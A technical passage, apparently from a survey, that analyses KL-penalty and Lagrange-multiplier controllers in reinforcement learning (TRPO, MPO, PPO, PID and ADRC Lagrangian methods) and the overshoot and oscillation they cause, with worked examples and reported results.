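The doubling rule detects a violation only after the policy has changed, whereas trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an older method, checks for one before accepting the change. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) began *Trust Region Policy Optimization* with a proof that a large enough KL penalty guarantees improvement. The coefficient in the proof is 4γ/(1−γ)² times the largest advantage, where γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is nearly 40,000, which would make updates uselessly small. The researchers found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably, so they limited the KL to δ instead.

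Each TRPO update first estimates G from the current batch and uses the previous calculation's approximation, in which the best multiplier is √(G/(2δ)), to compute the longest step that should keep the KL within δ. A line search then shortens the step until the actual KL on that batch is within δ and the estimated objective has improved. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the algorithm keeps the old policy if no step passes. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps large enough to wreck the policy.

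"Trust Region Policy Optimization" also compared TRPO with an otherwise similar method that used a fixed penalty and the best of several step sizes, spaced by factors of three. Both methods did well at balancing a pole and controlling a simulated swimmer, but only TRPO learned to hop and walk forwards. This is better evidence for enforcing a limit than the PPO benchmark is for adapting a penalty, though it comes from only four small tasks. TRPO also checks only the average KL over the situations in the batch, not the KL in each one.

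Maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO) solves for the multiplier directly. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, point out that rewards and KL have no common scale, which makes a penalty coefficient difficult to choose. They set a KL limit ε and find the multiplier, which they call the temperature η, by minimizing

g(η) = ηε + η E[log Σ π_old(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η)]

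The sum is over actions a (an integral if actions are continuous), the average is over situations s, and Q is the estimated value of an action. This is the dual function introduced at the start, with the previous policy in place of the reference model, and it is convex in a single variable. The improved policy is proportional to π_old exp(Q/η).

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, their values are 1 and 0, and ε is 0.1 nats. The dual function is lowest at η = 1.06, and the improved policy picks the better action 72% of the time. If all rewards are multiplied by 100, the minimum moves to η = 106 and the improved policy is unchanged. The doubling rule would handle the same change much worse. If the KL started exactly on target, the inverse-square law implies that it would become 10,000 times too large. Six doublings of the penalty would bring it down to 2.44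 times the target and a seventh to 0.61 times, and it would then alternate between those two values.

MPO's small steps make it practical to estimate the dual function from samples, whereas a large limit on drift does not. In the normal example, at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the tilted policy's mean is only 0.14 standard deviations from the mean of the policy that generated the samples.

Later methods vary the same step. *V-MPO* (2019) tunes the temperature through the dual function using data from the current policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (Jeong et al., 2020) gives every state its own temperature and takes several gradient steps on the dual for each batch, so that the limit is tight. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) adds a second multiplier for another constraint, shows that the dual function is jointly convex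 in the two multipliers, and finds that the solution meets the KL limit with equality.

These exact results hold only for the tilted distribution. MPO then trains the network to imitate that distribution, and the imitation can be inexact. Abdolmaleki and colleagues therefore put a second KL limit on the imitation step, and found that it made training much more stable.

### Measurements from 2026

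Sun and colleagues measured the KL of each update for several methods on four robot-locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with a million steps of experience and three seeds per task. Their method, RGPO, uses the doubling rule with a target of 0.02 and keeps β between 0.01 and 5. They counted an iteration as a spike if its KL exceeded 0.04. Each cell below gives the mean KL, the maximum KL and the share of iterations that spiked.

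| Task | TRPO (limit 0.01) | PPO with clipping | RGPO (target 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.007 / 0.010 / 0% | 0.243 / 11.59 / 79% | 0.021 / 0.038 / 0% |
| Walker2d | 0.007 / 0.010 / 0% | 0.119 / 0.621 / 73% | 0.020 / 0.042 / 0% |
| Ant | 0.005 / 0.010 / 0% | 0.409 / 7.271 / 84% | 0.020 / 0.045 / 0% |
| Hopper | 0.007 / 0.010 / 0% | 0.043 / 0.196 / 44% | 0.019 / 0.047 / 0% |

Three of RGPO's maxima are above 0.04, so its spike rates must be above zero but small enough to round to it. The contrast with clipping, where KL reached 11.59, is still stark. Clipping has no KL target, but a KL that high should alarm anyone who thinks of clipping as a limit on the size of an update.

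RGPO differs from the 2017 algorithm, however. It replaces the ratio π/π_old with a smooth function that reduces the influence of extreme samples, and it cuts an update short if the mean KL passes 0.1. The adaptive penalty still looks like the main reason KL stayed under control. The cut-off probably did little, since no recorded KL came near 0.1. The smooth function probably wasn't responsible either, since the mean KL was almost the same, at 0.0212, when Sun and colleagues replaced it with the ordinary ratio capped at 2 in a separate test on HalfCheetah.

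These figures also imply that no run spent long in a two-step cycle between 2.44 and 0.61 times the target, because half the iterations in such a cycle would have been spikes. A narrower cycle, such as one between 1.6 and 0.4 times the target, would have produced no spikes, and its mean would still have matched the target.

RGPO measures KL as an average over all the minibatches in an iteration, including the early ones, when the policy has barely moved. If the policy moves away from its starting point at a steady pace, its KL at the end is about three times that average. The KL of the completed updates may therefore have been well above 0.02. TRPO, by contrast, checks the KL of the step it takes.

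Tight control did not guarantee good performance. TRPO's reward was lower than clipped PPO's on all four tasks, and less than half as high on HalfCheetah and Ant. Sun and colleagues attribute this to TRPO making a single policy update per batch, while the other methods make ten passes. TRPO also took about 30 seconds per iteration, compared with about 4 for PPO. Schulman and colleagues had described the extra computation as slight, but their estimate assumed that the most expensive calculation used only a tenth of the data. RGPO's reward was clearly higher than clipped PPO's on Walker2d, less certainly higher on Ant, and similar on the other two tasks.

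### What one coefficient cannot do

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) offers an explanation for why clipping has usually outperformed the adaptive penalty. It proves that clipping has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose coefficient varies by sample. The coefficient is zero if the sample's ratio is inside the clipping band, or if it is outside and the gradient would push it back. If the ratio is outside and the gradient would push it further out, the coefficient takes the value that cancels the gradient.

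The proof is close to bookkeeping, since a free coefficient for each sample can cancel anything. But it does show what a single β lacks. With a single β, the penalty changes the effective advantage of an action with ratio w from A to

A + β(1/w − 1)

If an action has an advantage of 1 and its ratio has reached 1.5, stopping the ratio from rising further requires a β of 3. The same β subtracts 0.27 from the advantage of every action with a ratio of 1.1, which clipping would not affect. A β large enough for the few samples with extreme ratios is too large for the rest. Some of the equivalent coefficients are also negative, for good actions whose ratios have risen too far, and a multiplier on a KL limit can never be negative. For both reasons, clipping is not equivalent to dual ascent on a KL limit.

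Colletti and Holzinger tested four versions of PPO with five seeds each. Clipping and the per-sample penalty gave identical results, as the theorem implies. The adaptive penalty, with a target of 0.02, did about as well as clipping on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and somewhat worse on Hopper. It collapsed on Ant, with a return of 159 compared with 2,193 for clipping, and scored 553 on Humanoid compared with 660. Colletti and Holzinger attribute the shortfall to the adaptive penalty's single coefficient.

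That may be right, but they chose the penalty settings using CartPole, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and the penalty did worst relative to clipping on two tasks outside that group. A target of 0.02 may have suited Ant badly. Sun and colleagues used the same target on Ant and scored 1,043, compared with 709 for their own clipped PPO, although RGPO's smooth function also treats samples individually. A fair test would tune the target on Ant, with an ordinary ratio and a single β.

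## Oscillation and overshoot in safe reinforcement learning

The controllers described so far adjust a penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use the same kind of rule to limit harm, such as a robot's collisions with obstacles during training, and they have documented its failures in detail. The usual problem is delay. By the time the policy meets the limit, the penalty multiplier has risen too far.

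### Dual ascent on a safety cost

Safe reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the policy observes a state and chooses an action. The environment returns a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and action. Each step also has a cost, for example 1 if the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. If J is the expected total reward of an episode and J_C the expected total cost, the problem is to

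maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25.

PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in 2019, trains the policy with PPO to maximize J − λJ_C. After each batch it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d))

This is dual ascent with cost in place of KL, and K_I is the integral gain. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ. This leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged but stops a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates.

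The update rule implies a minimum amount of violation before the multiplier λ reaches its correct value, λ*. If λ starts at zero, each unit of excess cost adds K_I to it, so training must accumulate at least λ*/K_I units of excess before λ reaches λ*. With λ* = 1 and K_I = 0.01, that is 100 units, or ten updates that each exceed the limit by 10. A better policy optimizer cannot lower this minimum, so the developer has to raise the gain or start λ closer to λ*.

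### Why the multiplier oscillates

Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, analyzed the dynamics in continuous time. The problem is to minimize f(x) subject to g(x) = 0. For safe reinforcement learning, x stands for the policy's parameters, f for minus the reward, and g for J_C − d. Gradient descent on x and ascent on λ give

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = K_I g

where a dot means the rate of change over training. Differentiating the first equation gives

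ẍ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g) ẋ − λ̇∇g

and substituting the second gives

ẍ + Aẋ + K_I g∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

The symbol ∇² denotes a matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. The equation describes a weight on a spring, where the last term is the spring pulling x towards the constraint and Aẋ is friction. Platt and Barr showed that if A is positive definite, meaning that friction opposes motion in every direction, x settles at a point that satisfies the constraint. They also noted that x tends to oscillate before settling, with a frequency and settling time that depend on the gain.

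If f and g are both linear, A is zero and the oscillation never dies down. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) note in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that simultaneous discrete updates of x and λ diverge on such a problem, whereas alternating updates keep both bounded. A neural network policy is not guaranteed to have the curvature needed to damp the oscillation. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes an electronic circuit that obeys the same equations, and its voltages oscillated around the constraint when its builders increased the constraint forces.

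A one-dimensional example shows the effect of the gain. Let x be the cost, with a limit of 1, and let f = ½(x − 2)², so the reward is highest at x = 2. The correct multiplier and A are both 1. Training starts at x = 0 because an untrained robot barely moves and hits nothing. The multiplier stays at zero until x passes the limit, after which the oscillator equation applies.

| Integral gain | Highest cost above the limit | Lowest cost after that, relative to the limit | Highest multiplier | Total excess cost |
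|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74 | never below | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.55 | −0.09 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 1.44 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 1.73 | 0.15 |

At the lowest gain, the cost never oscillates, but it stays above the limit for a long time. Higher gains reduce both the peak cost and the total excess over the limit, but they make the multiplier overshoot its correct value by more.

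At a gain of 4, the multiplier reaches its maximum of 1.44 exactly when the cost falls back to the limit. The same holds at any gain that produces oscillation, because λ rises while g is positive and can start to fall only once g reaches zero. If the cost follows a regular wave, the multiplier follows the same wave a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) later. The penalty is therefore strongest just as the policy begins to comply and weakest when the cost is about to exceed the limit again.

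### Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel's experiments

Stooke and colleagues saw this quarter-cycle lag in real training runs on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that later work also relies on heavily. In these tasks, a robot moves around an open floor. It gets a small reward for approaching a goal and a large one for reaching it, after which a new goal appears. Hazards often lie in the way. Touching one adds to the cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot, so a policy that ignores cost tends to get more reward.

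Their main comparisons covered four tasks:

| Task | Robot | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | a simple point-like robot | 25 |
| CarButton1 | a wheeled car | 50 |
| DoggoGoal2 | a four-legged robot with 12 joints | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | the same four-legged robot | 200 |

With integral control alone, the cost oscillated in most Safety Gym environments, or overshot the limit and took a long time to settle. On DoggoButton1 this happened at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. To compare settings, Stooke and colleagues added up the excess cost over all training iterations k:

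Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

An iteration below the limit counts as zero, so a long safe period cannot cancel an earlier violation. They plotted this sum against the final return (the total reward of an episode), with four runs for each setting.

Raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. On DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues traced the lower return to the multiplier. With K_I at 0.1, the multiplier swung between extremes over the first 500 iterations, so the policy alternated between increasing reward and reducing cost. The algorithm estimates the cost at each iteration from a limited number of episodes, and a high gain passes the noise in that estimate directly to the penalty. With K_I at 0.001, the multiplier moved more smoothly but the cost oscillated.

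A proportional term gave them a way out of this trade-off. Their full rule is

λ = max(0, K_P (J_C − d) + K_I I + K_D ∂)

where I is the running sum of errors, which cannot go below zero, and ∂ is the recent rise in cost. Without the derivative term, the friction in the oscillator equation becomes

A + K_P ∇g∇gᵀ

The added matrix never reduces friction, whatever the shape of f. In the one-dimensional example, adding K_P = 3 at an integral gain of 4 cuts the peak excess from 0.36 to 0.18 and removes the swing below the limit. The total excess falls from 0.45 to 0.25, which equals λ*/K_I. This is the minimum for this integral gain because the sum of errors must still supply the whole multiplier once the cost has settled.

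Stooke and colleagues tested K_P values of 0.25 and 1. On DoggoGoal2, either value reduced most oscillations to the noise level for K_I above 0.0001, while returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 0.1. Proportional control also reduced the summed violations on all four tasks for K_I below 0.1. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and K_P made little difference. The best settings achieved a combination of high returns and low violations that no setting of integral control alone had matched.

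The derivative term responds before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues counted only rises in cost, so that the term would not hold back improvement, and compared smoothed costs 15 iterations apart to reduce noise. Derivative control removed the overshoot in DoggoButton1 both with and without proportional control. In PointGoal1, they raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training, and the cost climbed to the new limit more gradually with derivative control. However, in theory the derivative term weakens both the friction and the spring, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

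### The scale of the reward

The correct value of the multiplier depends on the scale of the reward. At the constrained optimum, the reward gradient equals λ* times the cost gradient, so multiplying every reward by ρ multiplies λ* by ρ without changing the best policy. To get the same training run, the developer must also multiply the controller's starting value and all its gains by ρ. If ρ is 10 and the developer leaves K_I unchanged, the minimum excess λ*/K_I grows tenfold.

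Stooke and colleagues scaled the rewards in PointGoal1 by 0.1, 1 and 10, with K_I at 0.001 and K_P at 0.1. The runs differed greatly, and multiplying the rewards by 10 had the same effect on training as dividing the gains by 10. They then rescaled the cost gradient at each iteration to the same length as the reward gradient, so that the two always contributed equally at λ = 1. With this change, the runs were nearly identical at all three reward scales. They also tried scaling by the ratio of two KLs, which measured how far the policy would move if it followed only the reward or only the cost. This worked too, but less well.

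OpenAI's percentage-based rule avoids most of this problem, although a tenfold increase in reward still makes its starting β ten times too small.

### Why momentum makes the lag worse

Momentum is a standard way to speed up gradient training, so it might seem a natural fix for a slow multiplier. Sohrabi and colleagues show why it tends to do the opposite. Their own rule, νPI, smooths the error e before using it in the proportional term:

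ξ_t = ν ξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν) e_t

λ_{t+1} = λ_0 + κ_p ξ_t + κ_i (e_0 + … + e_t)

For inequality constraints, the multiplier also has a floor at zero. With ν = 0, this is ordinary proportional-integral (PI) control, and each update changes the multiplier by

κ_i e_t + κ_p (e_t − e_{t−1})

Suppose κ_i is 0.1, κ_p is 1, and the excess cost falls from 10 to 6. Plain dual ascent raises λ by 0.6. The PI rule lowers λ by 3.4 because the cost is falling quickly, even though the cost is still above the limit.

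Sohrabi and colleagues proved that standard momentum is a special case of νPI. With step size η and momentum coefficient m, it corresponds to

κ_i = η/(1 − m) and κ_p = −ηm/(1 − m)²

The proportional gain is negative whenever m is positive. At a typical m of 0.9, κ_i is 10η and κ_p is −90η. Momentum keeps raising the multiplier in response to earlier violations, even as the current violation shrinks. A negative proportional gain therefore reduces the oscillator's damping. Nesterov momentum, a common variant, also has a negative proportional gain, −81η at the same m.

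Sohrabi and colleagues first trained a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes of data points. Each point adds one constraint with its own multiplier, and specialized solvers can compute the correct multipliers exactly. On two easily separable classes of iris flowers, the researchers tuned each method to minimize its distance from those values after 5,000 steps. Plain dual ascent, positive and negative momentum, and Adam, which adapts its step sizes, all oscillated and failed to converge. Only νPI reached the correct multipliers with no constraint violation, and it needed a κ_p of at least 1. Higher values of κ_p allowed a wider range of κ_i.

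The proof about momentum does not cover Adam, but Adam normally includes momentum. It also divides each step by the size of recent gradients, so a multiplier may still change by fairly large amounts when the violation is already small. Both features could contribute to the oscillation.

A second experiment trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and allowed each constrained layer to keep at most 30% of its channels. In this experiment, overshoot means removing too many channels, which lowers accuracy. The table gives averages over five seeds, with violations in percentage points. A negative violation means a layer kept fewer channels than the limit allowed.

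| Method | Test accuracy | Lowest violation | Highest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dual ascent | 84.1% | −27.8 | −5.2 |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | −26.3 | −2.3 |
| Momentum of −0.5 | 83.4–83.6% | about −27 | about −7 |
| Dual restarts | 85.3% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| νPI, κ_p = 8 | 86.2% | −1.7 | 0.1 |

A momentum of −0.3 gave almost the same result as −0.5, so one row covers both. Negative momentum has a positive proportional gain, but at these settings it is only about 0.2 times the step size, which is probably too little to help. Dual restarts reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint has slack. This works here because the code counts channels exactly, but a noisy cost estimate would trigger false resets. νPI can also fail, since raising κ_p too far left the network above the limit.

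The proportional term can also amplify noise. Sohrabi and colleagues trained an income classifier to give positive predictions at equal rates across ten demographic groups, and without smoothing, the amplified noise made training unstable. With smoothing (ν = 0.99), training accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89% for plain dual ascent, but both methods ended with the same largest violation, about 1.7%.

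The proportional term closely resembles an older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty of (c/2)g² to the objective. The gradient of that penalty is cg∇g, so the policy update is the same as if the multiplier were λ + cg, where cg is a proportional term. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that the two methods are equivalent when each multiplier update follows a single gradient step on the model. Outside that setting, it recommends the explicit augmented Lagrangian. PPO takes many gradient steps per batch, so the equivalence may be only approximate for PPO.

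### Later tests of PID control

Other researchers have found smaller benefits from PID control, or none. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with plain dual ascent, using TRPO to train the policy in both cases, and found no significant difference even after substantial tuning. On a task called Car Goal, the average cost was slightly lower with PID (13.7 versus 16.7), but the 99th-percentile cost was higher (83 versus 64). On another task, Reacher, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

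Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, still saw oscillation after switching to PID. They blamed windup in the integral term, which grows quickly when the limit is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. To fix this, they replaced the term's sum of past errors with a weighted average.

That prevents the build-up but brings back the lasting error of proportional control, because the cost has to stay somewhat above the limit to sustain the penalty. In their pseudocode, unlike in their equation, the average can rise but never fall. Their method had fewer violations than competing methods on two Safety Gym tasks, but it also changed exploration and cost estimation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new integral term.

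Plain dual ascent can also make a policy far more cautious than the constraint requires. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, includes eight tasks in which several policies jointly control one robot under a speed limit. On three of them, a Lagrangian version of PPO had an average cost of 0.00 and earned about half the return of unconstrained PPO. Overall, *Safety-Gymnasium* concludes that the Lagrangian method is a dependable baseline with limitations.

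Spoor, Serra-Gómez, Plaat and Moerland presented an empirical study of Lagrangian methods at a EurIPS workshop in 2025. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* for the finding that PID control often fails to outperform standard gradient ascent.

### Disturbance rejection and a moving target

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent violation figures. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats everything that affects the cost, including noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The controller also follows a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit.

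The experiments used PPO to train policies under a cost limit of 25, with five seeds per task. Each table cell gives the share of training episodes that exceeded the limit, the average size of the violations, and the average cost.

| Task | Plain dual ascent | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | 89.8% / 59.8 / 84.1 | 85.1% / 45.3 / 69.0 | 50.2% / 14.8 / 34.2 |
| CarCircle | 46.7% / 15.9 / 33.5 | 52.8% / 12.3 / 31.2 | 21.4% / 7.7 / 18.9 |
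| RacecarGoal | 80.9% / 31.2 / 54.2 | 72.3% / 27.1 / 49.0 | 47.1% / 12.3 / 30.1 |
| RacecarPush | 57.9% / 15.5 / 35.5 | 70.8% / 28.2 / 49.7 | 47.3% / 12.5 / 29.4 |

ADRC had the fewest violations on every task, but its average cost was still above the limit on three of the four. PID violated the limit more often than plain dual ascent on CarCircle and RacecarPush. These differences are uncertain because the violation rates had standard deviations of 13 to 25 percentage points across seeds. The PID controller also had a lower integral gain than plain dual ascent, 0.01 against 0.035, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the proportional and derivative terms.

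Once the moving target has reached the limit, the ADRC formula is the PID formula with a particular set of gains, so its advantage must come from the moving target, the choice of gains, or both. An ablation on RacecarGoal suggests both. The full method violated the limit in 33% of episodes, compared with 79% for PID. Removing the moving target raised ADRC's rate to 65%, and removing the automatic choice of gain raised it to 54%. If the policy starts below the limit, a moving target also penalizes a rapid rise in cost before it reaches the limit, much as derivative control does.

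The method's results depend strongly on one control gain, although Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe the method as robust to its settings. On RacecarGoal, the violation rate fell from 70% to 33% to 20% as they lowered the gain from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01. All three settings did better than the single PID setting tested, but a better-tuned PID controller might have closed much of the gap. The paper also reports two conflicting sets of CarPush results for several algorithms other than PPO.

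A low violation rate can also come more from keeping the average cost well below the limit than from controlling it accurately. On a hopping task with TRPO, PID held the average cost at 24.4, almost exactly the limit, yet 39% of episodes exceeded it. ADRC exceeded the limit in only 0.9% of episodes, but its average cost was 12.0, less than half the limit, and its return was 1,081, compared with 1,448 for PID. Even a controller that holds the average cost exactly at the limit will let many individual episodes exceed it, and a developer who wants few such episodes could set a lower limit.

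### A multiplier for every state

Zhang, Yang and colleagues address a harder version of the problem, in which the policy must be safe from every starting state, not just on average. Each state then needs its own multiplier, which a neural network supplies. Ordinary dual ascent oscillates more in this setting because raising the multiplier for a dangerous state also raises it for similar, safe states.

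Their method, ALaM, combines an augmented Lagrangian with a different way of training the network. It first calculates what each multiplier should be after the update,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) is the violation expected from state x and ρ here is the weight on the quadratic penalty. It then trains the network to predict these values. Training the network directly by gradient ascent, as earlier work had done, distorts the size of each step.

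On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, a single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network both oscillated markedly. PID control reduced the fluctuations but often lowered return. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that ALaM had the best overall balance of return and cost, and that replacing its regression step with gradient ascent increased oscillation. They present these results as learning curves without violation rates, so the results cannot be compared directly with the ADRC figures.

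### What the convergence theorems cover

Several theorems show that Lagrangian methods converge to a policy that is optimal and safe. According to Stooke and colleagues, the proofs by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) and by Paternain and colleagues (2019) rely on updating the multiplier λ more slowly than the policy. If λ barely changes while the policy trains, the policy stays close to the best one for the current λ. The method then approximates dual ascent on the true dual function, which removes the delay that causes the oscillation.

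But a slow multiplier also prolongs the initial violation. In the one-dimensional example, the gain of 0.25 produces no oscillation but has by far the largest total excess, 4.00. The minimum excess λ*/K_I grows without bound as K_I approaches zero. Training can therefore end where a theorem of this kind predicts even though the policy exceeds the limit for much of the run.

Other guarantees concern the average of all the policies in a run. The basic argument follows from the update rule. The floor at zero can only raise λ, so after T updates

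average of (J_C − d) ≤ (λ_T − λ_0)/(K_I T)

If λ starts at zero and never exceeds 10, then with K_I = 0.01 and 3,000 updates, the average excess over the cost limit is at most 0.33, even if the cost oscillates for the entire run. With a limit of 25, policies that alternate between costs of 0 and 50 have an average excess of zero, although every second policy is 25 above the limit. The average is the expected excess of a mixture that picks one of the run's policies at random for each episode. Developers normally deploy a single policy, usually one from near the end of training, and this bound does not limit its cost.

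The two methods from 2026 have their own proofs, which rest on strong assumptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues bound the average violation over time in a simplified model of how cost responds to the multiplier. In that model, aiming for a cost sufficiently below the limit eventually keeps the policy within it. The ALaM proof assumes that the reward is concave and the violation convex in the policy, and that each policy update finds the exact optimum. Neural network training satisfies neither assumption in general. To get closer to the exact optimum, the practical version of ALaM updates its multipliers only once every 200 policy steps. This reintroduces some of the delay that its quadratic penalty has to offset.

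## Whether the target-KL controller overshoots in the same way

OpenAI's 2019 controller accumulates the KL error in log β, much as the Lagrange multiplier in safe reinforcement learning accumulates constraint violation. The policy also takes many updates to respond to a new β, and the same kind of delay causes overshoot in safe reinforcement learning. A small model shows how large the overshoot could be here, and a few published logs provide a rough check.

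### A model with two variables

The model is an illustration, and its settings do not come from a real run. It builds on the normal example, in which the best policy for a given β has a KL of 1/(2β²). Let β* be the correct coefficient, meaning the one whose best policy has exactly the target KL, and put both quantities on a log scale:

x = log(β/β*) and y = log(KL/d)

At a given x, the policy therefore heads for y = −2x. Suppose each update closes a fraction a of the remaining gap:

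y ← (1 − a)y − 2ax

The controller multiplies β by 1 plus its gain K times the relative error in KL. For small errors, this gives

x ← x + Ky

Both lines use the old values of x and y, because the controller measures KL on responses that the policy wrote before the update.

If every update multiplies both x and y by the same number z, then z must satisfy

z² − (2 − a)z + (1 − a + 2aK) = 0

The loop oscillates when a is below 8K, because the roots are then complex. Their squared magnitude is the constant term, 1 − a + 2aK, so the oscillations die out if K is below ½.

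OpenAI's gain of 0.1 is therefore stable, but the loop oscillates unless the policy closes at least 80% of its gap in a single update. Real policies are probably much slower, since Ziegler and colleagues found that theirs were still short of the optimum after 2 million continuations.

How quickly the swings die out depends on the damping ratio, which is 0 if they continue forever and 1 if the damping is just strong enough to prevent them. Here it is approximately √(a/(8K)). If the policy closes 1% of its gap per update, the damping ratio is 0.11 and a full cycle takes about 140 updates. Each swing past the target is 75% as large as the one before it, in log terms. (The damping ratio alone gives about 70%, but the controller acts on a slightly old KL.) A KL that bottoms out 20% below the target would next peak about 18% above it. With the gain of 0.2 that Ramamurthy and colleagues describe,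 the damping ratio falls to 0.08.

A low enough gain would prevent the oscillation, as it does for safety multipliers, but the controller would barely be able to change β. At a = 0.01, the gain would have to be 0.00125 or less. With errors clipped at 0.2, β could then rise by a factor of only about 1.6 over a run of 1,950 updates.

### Windup from a KL of zero

The policy begins as a copy of the reference model, so its KL is zero and the relative error is −1. The controller clips this error to −0.2, which lowers β by 2% per update. It makes the same adjustment whether the KL is low because β is too high or because training has only just begun. If the KL stays below 80% of the target for 100 updates, this windup reduces β to 13% of its starting value.

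The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a simulation from the start of training needs the model in its original units. In the normal example, the policy's average reward m equals √(2 KL), and the best average reward at a given β is 1/β. Each update closes a fraction a of the gap:

m ← m + a(1/β − m)

Near the target, this reduces to the two-variable model. The table shows a run with a target of 10 nats, a = 0.01, OpenAI's gain and clip, and β starting at the correct value.

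| Update | KL (nats) | β relative to its correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| 63 | 10.0 | 0.29 |
| 109 | 22.1 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 17.4 | 1.54 |
| 194 | 10.0 | 3.25 |
| 249 | 6.2 | 1.27 |
| 297 | 10.0 | 0.54 |
| 328 | 13.0 | 0.88 |

When the KL first reaches the 10-nat target, β is less than a third of its correct value. β then starts to rise, but it is still too low to stop the KL from climbing for another 45 updates. The KL returns to the target after about 130 updates above it, and by then β has overshot to more than three times its correct value, which pushes the KL below the target. The swings then shrink and have almost disappeared by the end of a 1,950-update run.

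With β fixed at its correct value, the KL would rise towards 10 nats without passing it, so the controller causes all of the overshoot. But the controller also brings the policy to the target much sooner. With the same fixed β, the KL would be only 7.5 nats after 200 updates.

Without the clip, β would fall by 10% per update at the start, which would make the windup worse. But at the peak of 22.1 nats, β would rise by 12% per update instead of 2%, which would correct the overshoot faster.

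A faster policy overshoots less. The KL peaks at 13.8 nats when a = 0.1 and at 12.0 nats when a = 0.3. Starting with a higher β helps little when the policy is slow. If a is 0.01 and β starts at twice its correct value, β still falls to about a third of the correct value before the KL reaches the target.

### Three ways to limit the windup

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces OpenAI's 2019 experiments on writing style, includes the controller's code. The controller has no lower bound on β and starts adjusting it at the first update. OpenDILab's version is the same in both respects. Changing either would take a line or two of code, and adding a proportional term would also help. The table compares these changes in the simulation above.

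| Controller | Highest KL (nats) | Update at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rule | 22.1 | 109 |
| β cannot fall below half its starting value | 13.7 | 113 |
| β stays fixed for the first 200 updates | 12.1 | 261 |
| Added proportional term with a gain of 4 | 11.2 | 56 |

A floor on β works well here because β starts at its correct value. If the correct value were a quarter of the starting value, a floor at half the starting value would keep β at twice what it should be. The KL would then settle at 2.5 nats instead of 10, and the controller could not lower β to correct it.

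A delayed start gives the policy time to respond before the controller adjusts β. But if the initial β is badly wrong, nothing corrects it during the delay. With an initial β at half the correct value, the KL would reach about 30 nats by update 200. A developer could instead switch the controller on when the KL first reaches the target, but the controller would never switch on if β started too high.

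The proportional term multiplies β by exp(4e), where e is the current clipped error. This raises the damping ratio from 0.11 to about 1. At first the term lowers β to 45% of its value under integral control alone, so the KL reaches the target after only 38 updates. As soon as the KL passes the target, the term raises β. The drawback is that the term also reacts to sampling noise in the KL. A sampling error of 1.4%, the figure for a batch of 1,024 in the normal example, would move β by about 5.6%.

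### The curvature of KL

The simulation lets the policy respond equally fast at every β. Plain gradient training behaves differently. In the normal example, the objective is m − βm²/2, so a gradient step of size η gives

m ← m + η(1 − βm)

This update closes a fraction ηβ of the gap between m and 1/β, so the policy responds more slowly as β falls. The reward is linear in m, so the restoring force comes entirely from the KL penalty, whose curvature is β. This curvature corresponds to the term in Platt and Barr's damping matrix that multiplies the constraint's curvature by its Lagrange multiplier.

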